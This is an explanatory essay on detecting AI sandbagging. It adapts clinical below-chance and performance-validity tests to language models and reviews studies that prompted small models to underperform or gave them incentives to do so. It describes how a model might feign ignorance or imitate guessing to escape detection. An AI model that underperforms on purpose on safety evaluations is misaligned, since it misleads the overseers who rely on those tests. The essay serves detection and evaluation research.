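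Users of commercial models usually can't tell which kind they have. On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.16 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but 0.43 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far more confident than its 54% accuracy justified. They suggest that OpenAI's later training stages taught its models to report confidence more accurately, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which rewards either company used. Those models are also more than a year old. Nearly all the experiments that changed only the reward used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects in the largest current models is unknown.

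## What each format shows about deliberate underperformance

Checking stated probabilities against results works best when the model is trying to answer correctly. If the model is sandbagging, both its answers and its probabilities may misrepresent what it knows.

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 four-option questions about dangerous chemistry, and it gets 30 right. It may know almost nothing and be guessing, or it may know most of the answers and be choosing wrong ones on purpose. To decide between these explanations, a tester has to compare how likely each one makes the score:

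odds of sandbagging after the test = odds before the test × P(score | sandbagging) / P(score | inability).

If a sandbagging model is just as likely as an incapable one to get 30 answers right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds that the model is sandbagging.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, turned this kind of ratio into a statistical test and tried it on simulated agents. In each of 50 rounds, an agent chooses one of five actions and earns between 0 and 90 points, with more points for more dangerous outcomes. If its total reaches a limit, the tester shuts it down. Otherwise it can keep earning points unsupervised after the test, so an agent that maximizes points has a reason to hold back. With a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished such agents from an incapable one almost perfectly. With a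 limit of 100 points and 100 further rounds after the test, it was almost useless, because the lower limit pushes a capable agent toward the safest action, which the incapable agent always chooses. The test also requires exact probabilities for both kinds of behavior, and nobody has these for a real language model.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss or a disability, for example to get compensation after an accident. One of their tools is the symptom validity test, now often called a performance validity test when it measures ability, which typically consists of easy questions with two options each. Someone who can't remember has to guess, and will get about half of them right. Someone who gets far fewer right must know something about the correct answers, because consistently avoiding them takes as much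 knowledge as choosing them.

With 100 two-option questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of getting 35 or fewer right is

Σ C(100, *k*)/2¹⁰⁰ for *k* from 0 to 35, or about 0.0018.

Such a score would occur by luck only about 0.2% of the time. A score of 40 is much weaker evidence, since a guesser gets 40 or fewer about 3% of the time.

The test can be simple. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

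Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, calls a below-chance score the only statistical proof that a failure is intentional. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) still describes it as the best indicator of malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for some gain. But *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* notes that in hearing tests, a score below the lower limit for guessing can also reveal a systematic technical or procedural error. For instance, a reversed answer key would make an honest and able person appear to be faking.

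### A test that seldom catches anyone

The main weakness of forced-choice testing is that many people who fake a deficit don't score far enough below chance to be detected. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies the method caught 40% to 60% of people who were faking and correctly cleared about 95% of those who weren't. Many of the people it missed mixed right and wrong answers and scored about as well as someone guessing.

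Orthey and colleagues studied 37 students who pretended to be red-green colorblind and tried to imitate guessing on a standard 100-question test. The number of right answers was nearly useless for distinguishing them from simulated guessers, with an AUROC of 0.53. The order of right and wrong answers was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.69. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for real guessing. That difference is two standard deviations over 100 questions, but only one over 25. Imitating chance is therefore hard, at least for people, but it takes a long test to detect the difference.

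Using several tests helps detect deliberate underperformance. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three such tests in 1,032 people who reported injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. Below-chance results were more common when they counted all three tests than with any single one, and more common on sections that looked difficult than on those that looked easy.

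Clinicians also use cut-offs well above chance, because the questions are so easy that even people with serious brain injuries usually get nearly all of them right. Bigler warns that a score between chance and the cut-off is ambiguous. One of his examples is a man with severe brain damage, clearly visible on scans, who scored 78% on a test with a cut-off of 85%. He may not have been trying hard, but the injury may have damaged his motivation and attention.

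Looking for below-chance scores works less well on exams for language models because they usually have more than two options per question, which lowers the score expected from guessing. Suppose a model knows half of the answers, avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the rest. On 100 two-option questions, it will get about 25 right, far below the 50 expected from guessing. On 100 ten-option questions, it will get about 5 right, compared with the 10 expected from guessing, and a model that guesses on every question will get 5 or fewer right about 6% of the time.

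Exam questions also often have tempting wrong options. Few people hold false beliefs about which of two small sets of coins is worth more, but a model may have learned a common misconception about medicine or law. On a test with many such questions, it could score below chance without trying to underperform. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same questions under an ordinary prompt, where a misconception should produce the same wrong answers.

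### Three small models told to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) reports a preregistered test of the clinical method on three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of prompt, for 24,000 answers in total. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning. One prompt told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. Another, used on about a third as many questions, told it to choose the option it thought least likely to be correct.

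| | Honest answers | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, physics | 33.8% | 26.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, psychology | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama, physics | 27.4% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama, law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama, psychology | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama, economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
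| Phi, physics | 25.7% | 22.4% | 5.4% |
| Phi, law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| Phi, psychology | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |
| Phi, economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Guessing gives an average score of 10%, and a score on 500 questions had to be about 6% or lower to count as clearly below chance. Cacioli had decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored that low when the model was told to underperform. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

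Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. They gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject, so their results are weak evidence about whether the method can detect underperformance. Llama got worse in every subject by shifting its answers toward the middle of the list, choosing E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points despite the instruction.

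Asking for the least likely option lowered scores much more than telling the models to underperform. Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%, so these models knew enough to avoid correct answers but did not use that knowledge to avoid them when told to underperform. Cacioli suggests that "underperform" is a vague goal that a model can meet by giving worse answers of any kind, while choosing the least likely option is a well-defined task.

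Each of these scores is based on only about 167 questions, and four of the eight for Qwen and Phi are significantly below chance by the study's strict standard. Qwen's 12.0% in law is not below chance. Its honest score there was only 30.0%, and a model can't reliably avoid correct answers it doesn't know. Llama stayed above chance in every subject, even with this instruction.

### The same questions with the options rotated

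The first study used the same option order throughout, so Llama's preference for E and F could partly have come from how the test's writers arranged the wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the experiment with the same models and 2,000 questions, once in the original order and once with the options rotated by one to nine places. Rotation gives every option a new letter but leaves most options next to the same neighbors, so it is a weaker check than a full shuffle.

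After the rotation, Llama should have picked the same letter if it was choosing purely by position, or followed the option to its new letter if it was choosing by content. Cacioli had specified that Llama would have to pick the same letter on more than half of the questions to confirm a position rule. It did so on 37.3%, followed the content on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%, so the main preregistered result was ambiguous.

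But the overall pattern hardly changed. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E but only 4.3% when the correct answer was at A.

These figures also suggest that Llama was not avoiding correct answers, the behavior a below-chance test is meant to detect. Assuming the correct answers were spread evenly over the ten letters after rotation, Llama chose E about 72% of the time when E was correct and about 47% of the time when E was incorrect, so it still leaned toward the correct option.

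Cacioli proposes measuring how evenly a model uses the answer letters. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, Llama's score fell from 0.97 when answering honestly to 0.68 when told to underperform. Since some models favor certain positions even when answering honestly, a tester would need an ordinary run for comparison.

This evidence comes from one small model that followed an explicit instruction. The size of the effect also seems to depend on details of the setup, since Llama chose E for 31.8% of the same questions in the first study and 51.2% in the second. Other kinds of pressure might produce the same change in a model that isn't underperforming, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Cacioli notes that more capable models may choose wrong answers by their content. If so, below-chance scores might be the more useful sign.

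The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* evaluated ten detection methods and concluded that robust detection needs further work.

### Claiming ignorance in numbers

If the tester asks for a probability on every option instead of a letter, a model that feigns ignorance can give 25% to each of four options, and a model that has no idea will do the same. Both get the same score whichever option is correct, so asking more such questions would give the tester no evidence about what either model knows.

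In a forced-choice test, the model has to name a letter, and the tester can compare its letters with the answer key. To look ignorant over a long test, a model that knows the answers has to get about as many right as a guesser would. If it gets too few or too many right, or if its choices follow an odd pattern, the tester has some evidence that it isn't guessing.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem of deliberate underperformance, since a model that aims to appear harmless may still state probabilities that earn a poor score.

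Some false probabilities reveal that a model knows the answer. If a model gives the correct option 10% and each of the other three 30%, its Brier score is 1.08, worse than the 0.75 it would get by stating 25% for every option. An ignorant model might do this by bad luck on a few questions, but it couldn't do it on a hundred, because it wouldn't know which option to rate lowest. A model that does it consistently is like Savage's "perfect fool", whose reliable errors reveal the correct answers.

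Asking a model directly whether it sandbags is a poor substitute for either format. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to 3 of them, including one about whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on tests. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely answered yes to 6.

### Comparing the answers with the probabilities

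Asking for both a letter and a probability lets evaluators compare the two as another check. The case for this check so far rests on argument alone. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers told a model to underperform and then made this comparison.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, states a 25% probability for each answer, and gets 8 right. If its probabilities were accurate, it would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. The probability of getting 8 or fewer would be about 1 in 80,000, so the answers and the probabilities are inconsistent.

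The same check works when the stated probabilities vary. If *qᵢ* is the probability stated for answer *i*, and *R* is the number of right answers, the tester can calculate

*z* = (*R* − Σ*qᵢ*) / √(Σ*qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)).

The *z* score is the number of standard deviations between the actual and expected results, assuming that being right on one question doesn't affect the chance of being right on another. In the example, *z* is (8 − 25)/4.3, or about −3.9.

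A score of 8 out of 100 on four-option questions is far below chance, and stated probabilities help the tester work out why. A model that sincerely believes common misconceptions should be fairly confident in its wrong answers, so if it states 80% and gets 8 right, it may be misinformed. A model that states 25% is presenting its answers as guesses, but guessing almost never gives a score that low.

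The check can also reveal knowledge when the score is above chance. If a model states 25% on every answer but gets 60 of 100 right, its stated probabilities are clearly too low. The gap isn't necessarily deliberate, since the models tested on ConfidenceBench also stated 25% on "unknowable" questions but got more than 25% of them right.

Ordinary overconfidence can also make a model's stated probabilities inconsistent with its accuracy. If a model always states 95% and gets 60 of 100 questions right, its *z* is about −16, even if it was doing its best. A large discrepancy alone is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging. The evidence would be stronger if the same model, on the same questions, got 70 right with an average confidence of 70% under an ordinary prompt, then got 8 right with an average confidence of 25% when told that it was taking a safety test.

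A model that gives every answer a probability of 25% and gets 25 of 100 questions right passes the consistency check, whether it is ignorant or feigning ignorance. Any score from 17 to 33 is within the normal range for guessing. Asking for both answers and probabilities makes it harder to feign ignorance consistently, but a consistent result doesn't prove that a model is ignorant.

The closest work may be *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), which adapts validity checks from clinical psychology to models' reports of confidence. None of the earlier studies it reviews checked whether a model's responses were valid before analyzing its confidence. A questionnaire that a person answered carelessly or with the same number throughout would fail such a check. If a model writes 100 for nearly every answer, testers should similarly check whether the numbers carry any information before drawing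 conclusions about what the model believes.

### Following an instruction or pursuing a goal

Even a clear below-chance score doesn't show why a model avoided the correct answers. Similarly, in clinical testing, the *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* calls it an oversimplification to equate poor or invalid test performance with malingering. To conclude that someone is malingering, a clinician must also infer that an outside incentive, such as money or avoiding work, is motivating the behavior.

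*Lessons from a Chimp* argues that research on AI sandbagging doesn't rule out a much less worrying explanation, which is that models tend to follow instructions. In the study it discusses, researchers told a model to give a wrong answer if a correct one might provide dangerous information, and the model did worse than it did under a control instruction. Summerfield and his coauthors make a similar point about conflicts between goals. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, it might switch between them, and nobody would find that alarming, but the same behavior can look sinister when the scenario involves shutting the model down.

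The objection applies to Cacioli's experiments if someone uses them to argue that models want to hide their abilities. It doesn't undermine them as tests of a detection method, because researchers need a model they know is deliberately underperforming to check whether the method detects it.

One reply to the critics is that the ability to underperform is dangerous even if a model has no tendency to use it. Summerfield and his coauthors accept that this ability creates some risk, but consider it a different order of risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That answer is less reassuring when whoever gives the instructions benefits from a low score. A developer who wanted to pass a safety test could tell an obedient model to underperform, and so mislead the tester even though the model had no goal of its own.

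Some experiments use an incentive instead of a plain order. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers told models in the prompt that they would lose their sabotage capabilities if they got more than ten answers right, and that they had already reached ten. The test was clearly harmless. The researchers counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly under a plain prompt. They aimed to show that a model has a tendency to sandbag, not that it had done so on a particular test.

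Wrong answers in this setting are better evidence of strategy than wrong answers given under a direct order, but they aren't conclusive. The prompt also said the model needed to score low to remain deployed, and the model could have read that as an instruction. A model that answers a question correctly once may also miss it unintentionally the next time. For example, if a model misses 10% of such questions on a second ordinary run, missing 10% under the incentive wouldn't be evidence of sandbagging.

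Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* acknowledges that its scheming tests mix what models can do with what they tend to do, and that the two are hard to separate. A forum post, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, argues that researchers shouldn't report only a single behavioral number for scheming, because the usual automated measures are unreliable in ways that show up only when someone reads the full transcripts.

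Better controls could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give a model the same questions under an ordinary prompt, a direct order to do badly, an incentive to do badly with no order, and an equally strong incentive in a harmless story. If accuracy fell only under the direct order, following instructions would be the simplest explanation. If it also fell under the incentive alone, by more than it varied between ordinary runs, the case for strategic underperformance would be much stronger. Recording both an answer letter and a probability in all four conditions would also supply the missing test of whether a model's stated confidence falls along with its score.
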